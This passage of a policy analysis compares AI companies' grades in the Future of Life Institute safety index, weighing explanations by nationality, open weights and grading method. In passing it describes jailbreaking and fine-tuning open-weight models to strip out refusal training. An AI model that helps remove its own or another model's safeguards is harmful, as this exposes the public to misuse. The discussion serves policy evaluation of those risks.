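Triolo acknowledges limits to his argument. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which he considers perhaps the most capable evaluator in China, also builds models that compete with those it might evaluate. He sees little public evidence that the lab can demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings influence regulators' approval. Testing is a weaker safeguard than the independent checks FLI looks for if companies can refuse it or regulators can ignore the results.

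Outside China, Mistral also faults the grading, objecting that FLI penalises open-source work. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, gives a reason to take this objection seriously. "Safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model," he told Hall, including the permissions an AI agent receives and whether it runs in an isolated environment. With an open model, somebody other than the developer usually makes those choices, so an index of developers will miss that person's precautions or carelessness.

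A more suspicious version of this explanation concerns money. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models cut into their business. Stokel-Walker is writing about legislation, and anyone who extends the suspicion to the index would have to explain why FLI gives those same labs a C or C+ and accuses them of breaking their promises.

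### What each explanation predicts

All three explanations could be partly true. They lead to different expectations, though, if one of them does most of the work.

| Case | China explanation | Shared-profile explanation | Grading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Scores above a similar Chinese company | Scores about the same as a similar Chinese company | Rises under graders who rely less on company documents |
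| Meta since it changed course | Improves by its own choice, while Chinese companies wait for regulators | Improves, as a Chinese company would after the same changes | Improves on paper more than in behaviour |
| Chinese models under test | Share weaknesses where Chinese rules are silent | Perform like Western models with a similar profile | Perform better than their makers' grades suggest |

Mistral's low grade is hard to explain if only Chinese conditions produce low grades. A more modest explanation is that Chinese conditions lower grades, but so do other problems, such as Mistral's chief executive dismissing extreme risk. In that case, a Chinese company of similar size and openness should do worse than Mistral, because it would face Chinese conditions in addition to the same problems. DeepSeek is the closest match in the index.

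Under the grading explanation, the effect on Mistral depends on the kind of bias. If reviewers favour Western companies, Mistral should benefit. If they favour companies that write safety frameworks, Mistral is at a disadvantage along with DeepSeek, and both should do better in assessments that grade the models instead of company documents.

Meta is a useful test of these explanations because its practices changed while its nationality stayed the same. Since the previous edition it has closed the weights of its flagship model, expanded its safety framework and answered the survey it had skipped, and it rose from sixth place to fourth. It made these changes at about the same time, so we can't tell from the rise which of them mattered. Alibaba Cloud is a partial comparison because it has also kept its best models closed. If the shared-profile explanation is right, keeping them closed should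 have helped Alibaba Cloud as it helped Meta, unless closing the weights matters less than the documents Meta published along with that change.

Tests of Chinese models come closest to a check on the grading explanation, because a model's answers don't depend on whether its maker has published a policy. The China explanation predicts that models will refuse firmly on subjects that Chinese regulators police and less firmly on hacking or weapons, and that this will be true of closed Qwen models as well as open DeepSeek ones. The shared-profile explanation predicts that Mistral's models will have similar weaknesses, and that knowing the developer's nationality will add little once we know how open and how advanced a model is. CAISI called the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 "mixed", which could fit all three explanations. Tests can't settle everything, since no benchmark measures whether a company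 protects its whistleblowers.

### Where the explanations part

Part of the disagreement is about which of two gaps in the Summer 2026 index needs explaining, and both sides can be right about the numbers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average 2.32, which is 1.58 points above the three Chinese companies. People who blame conditions in China usually have that gap in mind. People who think the Chinese companies share a profile with Meta, xAI and Mistral point to the gap between those two groups, which is only 0.03 points.

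They also disagree about why Chinese companies release open weights. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission, says China has "opted to go all in on an open-source approach". Moolenaar and Garbarino call open release a deliberate state strategy, and the House Homeland Security Committee's text cites a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". After visiting Shanghai, Graylin thought the motives were more commercial than political. Company leaders told him that the government wasn't pressing them to close their models, and that Alibaba had closed some of its own for business reasons.

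This matters because open weights could fit either explanation. If Beijing wants the weights open, then any harm they do to a grade is partly an effect of Chinese policy, and Mistral releases its weights for a different reason. If the companies are trying to win customers from richer rivals, Mistral and DeepSeek release their weights for the same reason.

The explanations also differ on what would raise the grades. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Chinese officials recently announced plans for legislation covering the whole life of an AI system. If conditions in China are the main cause, a law that required tests for extreme risks should raise the grades of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek together. If the companies' profile is the cause, their grades should rise one at a time, as each company catches up with the leaders or decides to document its work.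 If the grading is the cause, the companies could raise their grades by publishing what they already do, without changing how they build or test their models.

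## Whether the result holds across graders and editions

If Chinese companies score low because of how they are graded, their scores should change when the indicators or reviewers change. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has changed both. It used 42 indicators in its first edition, then 33, 35 and 37 in the next three, and only four reviewers (Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur) have sat on all four panels. Other organisations have also rated some of the same companies.

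### Four editions side by side

The table gives the overall scores of the six low-graded companies, with a dash where FLI didn't grade the company. The last row gives the lowest score among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
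| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) |
| *Lowest of the top three* | 1.32 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |

Zhipu, as Z.ai was then known, finished above both xAI and Meta in the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). It was the only Chinese company in that edition, and it finished 0.21 points behind OpenAI, a smaller gap than its lead over either xAI or Meta. Zhipu scored 1.55 for risk assessment, about the same as Meta, while xAI had published no substantive tests and got zero. Zhipu and Anthropic were the only companies that didn't train on users' conversations by default. Zhipu may also have benefited from missing evidence, because FLI had no results on how easily its models could be jailbroken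 (tricked into ignoring their safeguards).

Zhipu's cooperation with FLI's survey explains only part of its lead over Meta. In 2024 FLI lowered the transparency grade by one step for any company that didn't engage with the survey, and only Zhipu and xAI gave substantial answers. But a full letter grade in one domain is worth only 0.17 points overall, and Zhipu led Meta by 0.46. FLI also considered giving an extra third of a point to companies with far fewer staff or much weaker models, and found that this wouldn't have changed the ranking.

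Z.ai and Meta have swapped places in every edition since. In Winter 2025, Z.ai was ahead by 0.02 points. The Independent reported that Chinese companies had the lowest overall grades in that edition, which was true of DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud but not of Z.ai. The five companies below the top three were all within 0.19 points of each other, too close for their order to mean much.

The gap between the Chinese companies and their weaker Western rivals has changed direction. In 2024, Zhipu scored 0.41 points above the average of xAI and Meta. The Chinese average was 0.65 points below theirs in Summer 2025, 0.10 below in Winter 2025 and about 0.25 below in Summer 2026. Adding Mistral to the Western average shrinks the Summer 2026 gap to 0.03.

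### Why the Chinese scores jumped in Winter 2025

In its Summer 2025 report, the Future of Life Institute called its method "rather Western-centric" and warned that this might lower the scores of Zhipu and DeepSeek. For the next edition, it gave reviewers fuller notes on Chinese regulation and added two reviewers, one of whom, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Zhipu's score then rose by 0.50 and DeepSeek's by 0.65, while xAI's and Meta's changed by less than 0.1.

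FLI published numerical domain scores for both 2025 editions, which show where the changes came from. Each cell gives the Summer score, then the Winter score.

| Domain | Z.ai (Zhipu) | DeepSeek | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0.35 → 1.50 | 0 → 1.00 | 0 → 1.18 | 1.00 → 1.18 |
| Current harms | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.85 → 1.67 | 1.50 → 0.57 | 1.65 → 1.33 |
| Safety frameworks | 0 → 0.88 | 0 → 0.55 | 1.50 → 1.50 | 1.50 → 1.62 |
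| Existential safety | 0 → 0.33 | 0 → 0 | 0.23 → 0.40 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| Governance | 1.35 → 1.08 | 1.35 → 1.14 | 1.85 → 1.20 | 0.85 → 1.28 |
| Information sharing | 1.00 → 1.92 | 0 → 1.74 | 2.30 → 2.20 | 1.00 → 0.85 |

DeepSeek is the most revealing case because the panel judged it on the same model, R1, both times. It still had no published safety framework and hadn't answered the survey, yet its overall score nearly tripled in five months. According to the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 report, reviewers credited DeepSeek for contributing to Chinese safety standards, and Chinese companies for incident reporting that the law requires. Some of DeepSeek's employees had also become more outspoken about extreme risks, but that change in conduct seems too small to explain a rise from 0 to 1.74 in information sharing.

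A change in indicators probably also helped DeepSeek. FLI dropped two tests of how well models withstand attacks because it couldn't repeat them on newer models. DeepSeek had stood out in Summer 2025 for its high failure rates under attack, and its score for current harms doubled in the next edition.

Z.ai's rise was due more to what the company did or disclosed. It was the only company in the index to tell FLI that it lets outside testers publish their results without censorship. But its framework score also rose, from 0 to 0.88, although it hadn't published a framework. Reviewers credited it for investing in a safety team and promising to disclose system prompts to regulators if a model proved too risky.

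The changes affected Western companies too. FLI moved lobbying from governance, where it was one of five indicators, to information sharing, where it became one of ten. The governance score rose by 0.43 for Meta, which had lobbied against several safety laws, and fell by 0.65 for xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, had backed a Californian safety bill. Moving the indicator could explain both shifts, though other evidence may have contributed.

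Two Chinese companies gained half a point or more when FLI changed how it graded them, which is good evidence for the grading explanation. But the notes, the reviewers and some indicators all changed at once, so nobody outside the panel can tell which mattered most. A large gap also remained, with Z.ai 0.96 points behind Google DeepMind even at its highest score.

The gains didn't last. All three Chinese scores fell in Summer 2026, DeepSeek's by 0.55, even though FLI kept the notes on Chinese regulation. Part of the drop seems to come from reviewers grading the same lack of evidence more harshly. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud each got a D for risk assessment in Winter 2025, when FLI was urging both to publish at least basic model evaluations. Each got an F for much the same omission in Summer 2026.

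Whistleblowing shows the same problem. Z.ai and DeepSeek had no public whistleblowing policy in either edition, but their governance grades fell from D to F. In the Summer 2026 report, the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that reviewers disagreed about such cases. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower.

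### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Axios put both changes near the top of its report. Meta's rise in rank overstates its progress, because it would have come fourth even with its Winter 2025 score of 1.10. Both xAI and Z.ai had dropped below that score.

However, Meta's score improved by 0.22. FLI rounds domain scores down, as the Winter 2025 results show (Google DeepMind's 2.68 for risk assessment became a C+), so each Summer 2026 letter grade covers a range of scores. These ranges show roughly in which domains a company gained or lost.

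| Domain | Change for Meta | Change for xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | +0.1 to +0.5 | -0.2 to -0.5 |
| Current harms | -0.3 to -0.6 | -0.6 to +0.1 |
| Safety frameworks | +0.1 to +0.4 | -0.2 to -0.5 |
| Existential safety | -0.3 to +0.4 | -0.4 to +0.3 |
| Governance | 0 to +0.4 | -0.5 to -1.2 |
| Information sharing | +0.5 to +0.9 | -0.9 to -1.2 |

Most of Meta's improvement can be traced to what the company did. FLI credits it with more internal and external testing, a more detailed framework and a bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws) that covers catastrophic risks. Reviewers also noticed a change of attitude after the leadership reshuffle. The two new indicators can't explain the rise, because both belong to current harms, the one domain where Meta clearly lost ground. In that domain, reviewers cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety and incidents with sexual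 companion chatbots.

More than four fifths of xAI's 0.52-point fall must have come from domains other than current harms. Reviewers criticised Grok for the mass generation of child sexual abuse material and for undressing people in images, but xAI's current harms score could fall by only 0.57 points, which would lower its overall score by less than 0.10.

The biggest losses were in governance and information sharing, and xAI's failure to answer the survey is relevant to both. In Winter 2025 xAI had no public whistleblowing policy, but it described in the survey who oversaw complaints, how investigations stayed independent and how it protected people who came forward. In Summer 2026 it gave reviewers no answers. xAI may still have the same policy, so this part of the fall reflects a loss of evidence and not necessarily a change in how the company treats its staff. An index that rewards disclosure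 can still reasonably mark xAI down for choosing not to explain the policy.

Critics also faulted xAI's safety work itself. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment, including a lack of data on whether its model could automate AI research. Others objected that its framework doesn't name anyone with the authority to act on a dangerous result.

The panel also changed between these editions, with Robert Trager of Oxford joining and Jessica Newman and Dylan Hadfield-Menell leaving. A reviewer who is strict with everyone would lower all the scores, so the change of panel could explain why Meta and xAI moved in opposite directions only if the old and new members disagreed about these particular companies, which outsiders can't check.

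### Who answers the survey

Z.ai is the only company that has answered the survey for all four editions. OpenAI declined to take part in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind first gave full answers in Winter 2025.

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Pointed to public sources | No | No | Yes |
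| DeepSeek | – | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | No | No |
| Mistral | – | – | – | No |

In Summer 2026, Z.ai was the only one of the three Chinese companies to answer, and Meta was the only one of the three lower-scoring Western companies to do so. They had the two highest scores of the six, averaging 1.10, against 0.58 for the four that didn't answer. Answering may not explain the difference, because a company with more to report also has more reason to reply.

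Z.ai answered the survey and scored 0.88, while Alibaba Cloud didn't and scored 0.87. Their letter grades matched in five domains and differed only in governance, where Z.ai got an F and Alibaba Cloud a D-, even though Z.ai had answered a survey with 16 questions about whistleblowing. FLI found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai, whereas Alibaba's published code of ethics says that employees have channels for raising concerns. This may have been enough to put Alibaba Cloud ahead, despite a documented case of retaliation against someone who reported a sexual assault.

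Answering has little direct effect on a company's score. With equal weights, moving from an F to an A on that indicator would add 0.07 points overall. The answers matter more when a company has a policy that outsiders can't otherwise see, as xAI did in Winter 2025. They can't make up for a missing policy, and a company with good public documents may hardly need them; Anthropic came first in Summer 2025 without answering.

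### What other graders find

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates the safety frameworks that companies publish. Chow's *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* reported that xAI had the weakest risk management of the companies assessed in SaferAI's first ratings, from October 2024. xAI had not published a final framework at the time. In SaferAI's 2025 ratings, xAI scored 18%, close to Google DeepMind's 20% and Meta's 22%. Anthropic and OpenAI were well ahead, with 35% and 33%.

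SaferAI researchers later scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the business AI company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would reach 51%, well above Anthropic's score. The scores measure what companies promise in writing and don't show whether they keep those promises.

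These ratings can't test the Chinese scores directly, because SaferAI can only rate companies that have a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one, including Meta and xAI but not Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral. Grouping companies only by whether they have published a framework would therefore put Mistral with the Chinese companies, apart from Meta and xAI.

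SaferAI's ratings cast some doubt on the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta. FLI's panel gave Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI the same 1.50 for safety frameworks in Summer 2025, but by Winter 2025 Google DeepMind was more than 0.8 points ahead of both. In the meantime, Google DeepMind had updated its framework to cover manipulation and misalignment. SaferAI has updated its ratings since then, most recently in July 2026.

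SaferAI is not a fully independent check on the index, because FLI uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence for the safety frameworks domain. AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's project for tracking what the leading companies do about extreme risks, is not fully independent either, because FLI reuses its list of safety papers. That list included only Meta among the six low-graded companies. Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025, so it is mainly of historical interest.

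Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025 is a better test because it comes from a separate team and covers five of the six low-graded companies (all but Z.ai). It scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and use after release. DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18 and xAI 14. The two Chinese companies averaged 29 and the three Western ones 21.

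FLI published its Winter 2025 edition in the same month. DeepSeek and Meta were almost level in both indexes, but xAI led the lower group in FLI's ranking and came last of the five in Stanford's. Stanford's scores show that a different set of questions about disclosure can put Chinese companies ahead. Many of its questions have little to do with catastrophic risk, however, so the scores don't establish that DeepSeek is safer than Meta.

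Anthropic (46), Google (41) and OpenAI (35) still scored above all five in the Stanford index, although OpenAI was only three points ahead of DeepSeek.

### Which differences are large enough to trust

Since Summer 2025, the low-graded companies' scores have changed by an average of 0.32 points between editions, compared with 0.11 for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of that movement reflects real changes, such as Meta's additional testing, rather than noise. But a gap of less than about 0.3 between two low-graded companies could easily disappear in the next edition.

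A single reviewer can also noticeably change a company's score. FLI required at least three reviewers per domain in Winter 2025. If only three graded each domain, replacing one with a reviewer who graded a company a full letter lower in every domain would lower its overall score by 0.33. With seven reviewers, the score would fall by 0.14. Either change could have reordered most of the lower group that winter.

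By this standard, Meta's 0.44-point lead over Z.ai in Summer 2026 is probably meaningful, as is Z.ai's 0.55-point lead over Mistral, but the order of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI doesn't mean much. Z.ai, xAI and Meta have each led the lower group at least once, and a different company has come last in each edition, first Meta, then DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral each came last in the first edition that included them. They may have been weaker companies, or they may not yet have published the kinds of documents FLI looks for.

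DeepSeek's position is steadier than most. It scored below Z.ai, xAI and Meta in all three editions that included it, though only 0.08 below Meta in Winter 2025.

The top three have been the same in every edition, despite changes to the indicators and the panel. Since 2024, no other company has come within half a point of them. In Winter 2025, a change in grading closed most of the gap between the Chinese companies and Meta and xAI, but the Chinese companies were still about a full point behind the leaders. All of these comparisons may miss unpublished safety work, because FLI, SaferAI and Stanford depend heavily on what companies disclose.

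## Whether releasing open weights lowers the grade

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have led every edition of the index, and all three keep their strongest models closed. DeepSeek and Mistral, which came last in Summer 2026, let anyone download theirs. Releasing open weights may therefore lower a developer's grade. It could do so directly, through an indicator on whether outsiders can remove a model's safeguards, or indirectly, because a developer has less control over a model that runs on other people's computers and so has less to report about how it keeps the model safe.

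### Which flagship models were open

| Company | Flagship model | Weights when graded | Current harms | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM 5 | Open | C- | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | V4 | Open | D- | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | Open | F | 0.33 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | Closed | C- | 0.87 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Closed | D- | 1.32 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | Closed | F | 0.65 |

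Alibaba Cloud is easy to misclassify because it released eight other Qwen 3.5 models, the largest with 397 billion parameters. It presented Max separately, as a preview of its next flagship, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists Max's weights as protected. For xAI, FLI cites Grok 4.2 instead of Grok 4.1 in its evidence on this point, but the only open xAI model FLI lists is the much older Grok 1.

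xAI failed with a closed model, so a company doesn't need open weights to get a bad grade. On average, though, the companies with open models did worse, at 0.56 against 0.95. That gap of 0.39 points is much larger than the 0.03 between the Chinese companies and their weaker Western rivals.

Meta accounts for about half of the gap between the open and closed companies' average scores. Without Meta, the closed companies average 0.76. Scores also vary more among the open companies, where Z.ai finished 0.55 points above Mistral, than between the two groups. The closest match in the table is between Z.ai, which has an open flagship, and Alibaba Cloud, which has a closed one. Both are Chinese, and they finished 0.01 points apart. However, Z.ai answered FLI's survey and Alibaba Cloud didn't, which may have raised Z.ai's score enough to hide a small penalty for openness.

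### The fine-tuning indicator

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Companies use it to adapt a model to their own work, but it can also undo the training that taught the model to refuse dangerous requests. One of the nine indicators under current harms, "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", covers whether a developer prevents this.

FLI distinguishes hosted fine-tuning from releasing a model's full weights. In hosted fine-tuning, customers adapt the model on the developer's platform, where the main safety filters stay on. Anthropic offers this for an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, and Google for several Gemini models, while OpenAI is winding its service down. When a developer releases the full weights, users can change the parameters and may disable every protection, unless the developer has built in controls that resist tampering. FLI found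 no such controls in the flagship models of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, or in the older or smaller models that Meta, xAI and Alibaba have released.

If a company publishes nothing about fine-tuning or releasing weights, FLI assumes that the public can't fine-tune its models or get their weights. FLI therefore doesn't lower the company's score on this indicator, whereas a company that publishes nothing about its tests for biological risk gets no credit for them. The difference makes sense, because nobody can retrain a model without access to it, but a developer can do well on this indicator just by not releasing its weights.

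The indicator has little effect on the overall score. If reviewers weighted all nine indicators equally, the difference between an A and an F on this one would be 0.44 points in the current harms score and 0.07 points in the overall score. Adding 0.07 to the overall scores of Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral would not change their ranks or letter grades.

FLI also gives credit for open weights elsewhere. Under user privacy, a company gets credit if customers can run its best model on their own machines, and under existential safety, open weights count as support for outside researchers. Existential safety has only four indicators, so with equal weighting, a C instead of an F for that support would add 0.08 points to the overall score, slightly more than the fine-tuning indicator can take away.

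Reviewers can use different weightings, and one who considers removable safeguards a grave danger could mark an open model down much further, but there is little sign that any did. For current harms, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral got a C-, a D- and an F, the same set of grades as Alibaba Cloud, Meta and xAI. FLI's summary of the reviewers' comments on this domain covers benchmark scores, real-world incidents and military work, but not open weights. Its recommendations to the three open-weight companies don't include closing their models or making the safeguards harder to remove.

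The matching grades don't prove that releasing open weights had no effect. Reviewers marked Meta and xAI down for scandals involving children and sexual content, and without those scandals the closed models might have graded higher than the open ones. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which both got a C-, are a better comparison because neither had a scandal on that scale.

### Less control and less to report

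Once a developer releases open weights, it can monitor users and update safeguards only on its own service. This loss of control should matter most for two indicators, risk treatment and incident reporting. Risk treatment is the part of the safety frameworks domain that covers containment, safeguards in use and continuous monitoring. Incident reporting is included because a developer may never hear about misuse on someone else's server.

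Suppose that a company loses full marks for risk treatment, incident reporting and fine-tuning because it releases open weights. With equal weighting, its overall score would fall by 0.31 points. That is enough to affect how the low-graded companies compare with each other, but Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral trail Google DeepMind by an average of 1.45 points. The assumption also overstates the loss, because companies with closed models don't earn full marks for risk treatment either, and even Anthropic got only a B- for its safety framework.

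Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral also run their own services. According to FLI, DeepSeek and Z.ai train on their users' inputs by default, and Mistral sells an enterprise version of its chatbot, Le Chat. The three companies control these services as much as OpenAI controls ChatGPT, and could publish how they monitor them.

Most of the evidence missing for these companies concerns work they would do before a release or internally, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, writing a safety framework and protecting whistleblowers. Releasing open weights doesn't prevent any of this work. Roughly half of the 0.39-point gap between the open and closed companies comes from risk assessment and governance, where a company can improve its grade and still release open weights.

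If anything, openness makes testing more important, because a developer can't recall a model after releasing it. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes several tiers of openness, with access depending on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. By that standard, a company should have more to report about its tests if its model is open than if it is closed.

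Alibaba Cloud and Meta give further reason to doubt that releasing open weights explains thin safety documentation. Alibaba Cloud kept Qwen 3.5 Max on its own servers but published neither a safety framework nor any tests for biological and chemical risks. Meta published a framework while its flagship was still an open Llama model, and in Summer 2025 the panel scored that framework level with Google DeepMind's.

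### Mistral as a comparison

Mistral, which isn't Chinese, got grades similar to DeepSeek's. The two have the same letter grade in five of the six domains, and DeepSeek's overall score is 0.14 points higher, too small a difference to rank one above the other. If conditions in China lowered grades in addition to everything else, DeepSeek should have scored clearly below Mistral. The comparison is imperfect because Mistral had problems of its own, including weak results on safety benchmarks and a chief executive who dismisses extreme risk.

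Mistral is weaker evidence that releasing open weights lowers the grade, because Z.ai releases its flagship just as openly and did much better. In its reply to Axios, Mistral said that businesses decide how to fine-tune and deploy its models and can "build in the specific safety controls their context requires". It also argued that it is risky for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone else, and that open models under independent scrutiny are a check on that risk.

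This defence is fair when the customer is a bank or hospital that wants more safeguards than Mistral supplies, but the fine-tuning indicator is about users who want fewer. Mistral's worry about concentrated power is also reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the company has no published safety framework or whistleblowing policy, since it could publish both and keep its models open.

### Meta's turn away from open weights, and back

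Meta stopped releasing the weights of its flagship model in April 2026. Its previous generation, Llama 4, had gone badly, and critics alleged that benchmark answers had got into the training data. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the reorganisation that followed and says that Meta was positioning itself to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. At the time, Meta said it hoped to release later versions openly, according to The Next Web (2026).

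Meta's score for current harms fell after it closed its weights, from 1.33 in Winter 2025 to a D- (below 1.0). If open weights had been holding Meta back, closing them should have helped most directly in this domain. FLI had added indicators on incidents and military use, which probably outweighed any gain from protecting the weights. Meta improved in the domains where it had done more testing and published more.

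Closing the model also reduced the evidence available about Meta. FLI has no results for Muse Spark from any of the four sets of safety benchmarks it uses, though it has results for all eight other companies. Researchers can test an open model without asking its developer, but when Muse Spark came out, Meta let only selected partners connect their own software to it, which probably explains the missing results.

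The earlier scores aren't evidence that releasing open weights lowered grades much either. In Winter 2025, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek all had open-weight flagship models, and each scored within 0.15 points of xAI, whose flagship was closed.

Meta returned to open weights on 15 October 2026 with the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as a later version than the one the panel graded. The original Muse Spark was therefore closed throughout the grading period, and the October release did not affect Meta's D+.

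### Whether open release can come with full safety testing

Developers can take safety measures before releasing a model's weights, as Meta did with Muse Spark Open. Meta reports in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the model additional safety training because of the particular risks of open weights. It also evaluated the model for the most severe risks under its safety framework and found that it met the thresholds for release. Meta published detailed results in a model card, but released the weights before the full evaluation report was ready.

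Fine-tuning remains a concern even after additional safety training. Meta's announcement mentions no tamper-resistant controls. PyTorch, the software project whose tools many developers use to build models, describes support for retraining Muse Spark Open through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Businesses can use those tools to teach the model their own procedures, but someone could also use them to train away its refusals.

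Alibaba released a model of similar ability two months earlier with far less documentation. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* scores Qwen3.8-Max at 58 and Muse Spark 1.2 at 57 on a composite capability index. Alibaba unveiled Qwen3.8-Max on 2 August 2026 and released its weights within a week, the first time it had done so for a Max model. It had not yet published a technical report or model card when the article appeared. If FLI judges Alibaba Cloud on this model in its next edition, the grade will show directly what happens when a Chinese company releases the weights of its flagship model.

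OpenAI and Google DeepMind release the weights of only their weaker models. FLI classes OpenAI's gpt-oss family and Google's Gemma 4 as non-frontier and grades both companies on closed models. OpenAI's open gpt-oss-safeguard models support custom safety policies, so an open release can give customers some of the control that Mistral says they want. OpenAI released some open weights and still finished second, with a C. That doesn't show how it would score if it released GPT 5.5's weights, and none of the top three has had an open flagship since the index began in 2024.

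Amazon joined the companies with open models when it released Ergo on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo ranks first among American open-weight models on seven coding benchmarks. On Amazon's own software engineering test, Ergo solved 65.4% of tasks, compared with 85.3% for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5. The announcement leads with coding ability, speed and price, which aren't evidence about safety. FLI doesn't grade Amazon, so there is no evidence yet from Ergo of how the panel would grade a rich American company whose flagship model is open.

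### Why companies give their models away

Chinese companies have good commercial reasons to release weights. Some customers abroad don't want to send their data to China, and with open weights they don't have to. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* points out that any provider can run the model, including providers that keep no customer data. Those providers also supply the computing power. This should matter most to companies that American export controls have left short of chips, because they can win users abroad without serving them all themselves.

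Reputation matters too. DeepSeek was a little-known startup until its R1 model moved American share prices, and Chinese developers have since competed to have the best open model. Moonshot AI and Z.ai took turns leading while Alibaba kept its best models closed. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, then the largest and best-performing open model. Alibaba says it has released more than 460 Qwen models, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.

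A developer can still make money from an open release. Companies that earn more than $50 million a year from selling access to Qwen3.8-Max, or coding assistants built on it, need a separate licence from Alibaba. Alibaba can negotiate with these companies, while smaller users get the model free and help to spread it.

Alibaba's record also suggests that Beijing's encouragement explains only part of this. The company kept its Max models closed from January 2025 until August 2026, which it could hardly have done if it had been under orders to open its best models. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* suggested that the company cared more about earning revenue from those models than about reach. Official support for open source may still have made release an easier choice, especially for a company already inclined towards it.

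Mistral's motives are fairly similar. It is much smaller than its American rivals and offers customers a way to use AI without depending on them, much as open weights let an American company use Qwen without depending on a Chinese server. According to FLI, Mistral makes European sovereignty a selling point in its defence work.

Meta and Amazon don't need open weights to make up for a chip shortage or to reassure customers who distrust Chinese servers. Meta talks about the freedom to run advanced models anywhere, including at home, and Amazon says its customers asked for more control. But both companies advertise their rank among American open models, which suggests they are partly responding to the Chinese ones.

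Two motives for releasing open weights, the chip shortage and official encouragement, are specific to Chinese companies. Open weights account for little of the gap in safety grades between these companies and the leaders, so the two motives would explain little of it even if they were the only reasons for open release.

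## Safety documents and the pace of release

A company that releases open weights can still write a safety framework and test its models for dangerous abilities. By June 2026, Meta and xAI had published both a framework and tests of their flagship models for biological and chemical danger. The other four low-graded companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, had published neither.

| Company | Safety framework | Biological and chemical tests of the flagship | Frameworks grade | Risk assessment grade |
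|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Several kinds, with a risk level before and after safeguards | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | Benchmark scores, no risk level | D | D- |
| Z.ai | No | No details | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | None | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | No | None | F | F |
| Mistral | No | None | F | F |

These two domains make up a third of the overall score and account for at least 0.22 points of Meta's 0.45-point lead over Alibaba Cloud. If Z.ai had Meta's grades in both, its overall score would rise from 0.88 to between 1.10 and 1.38, about level with Meta's 1.32.

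A weak safety framework earns much less credit than a strong one. xAI's framework got a D, one step above the D- that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got without one. xAI still ranked below both companies overall.

The table is weak evidence for the China explanation. The two companies with frameworks, Meta and xAI, are both American, but the table covers only six companies. If nationality made no difference, there would still be a one-in-five chance that both frameworks belonged to Western companies. Mistral, which is French, has published as little as DeepSeek.

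### What Meta's framework commits it to

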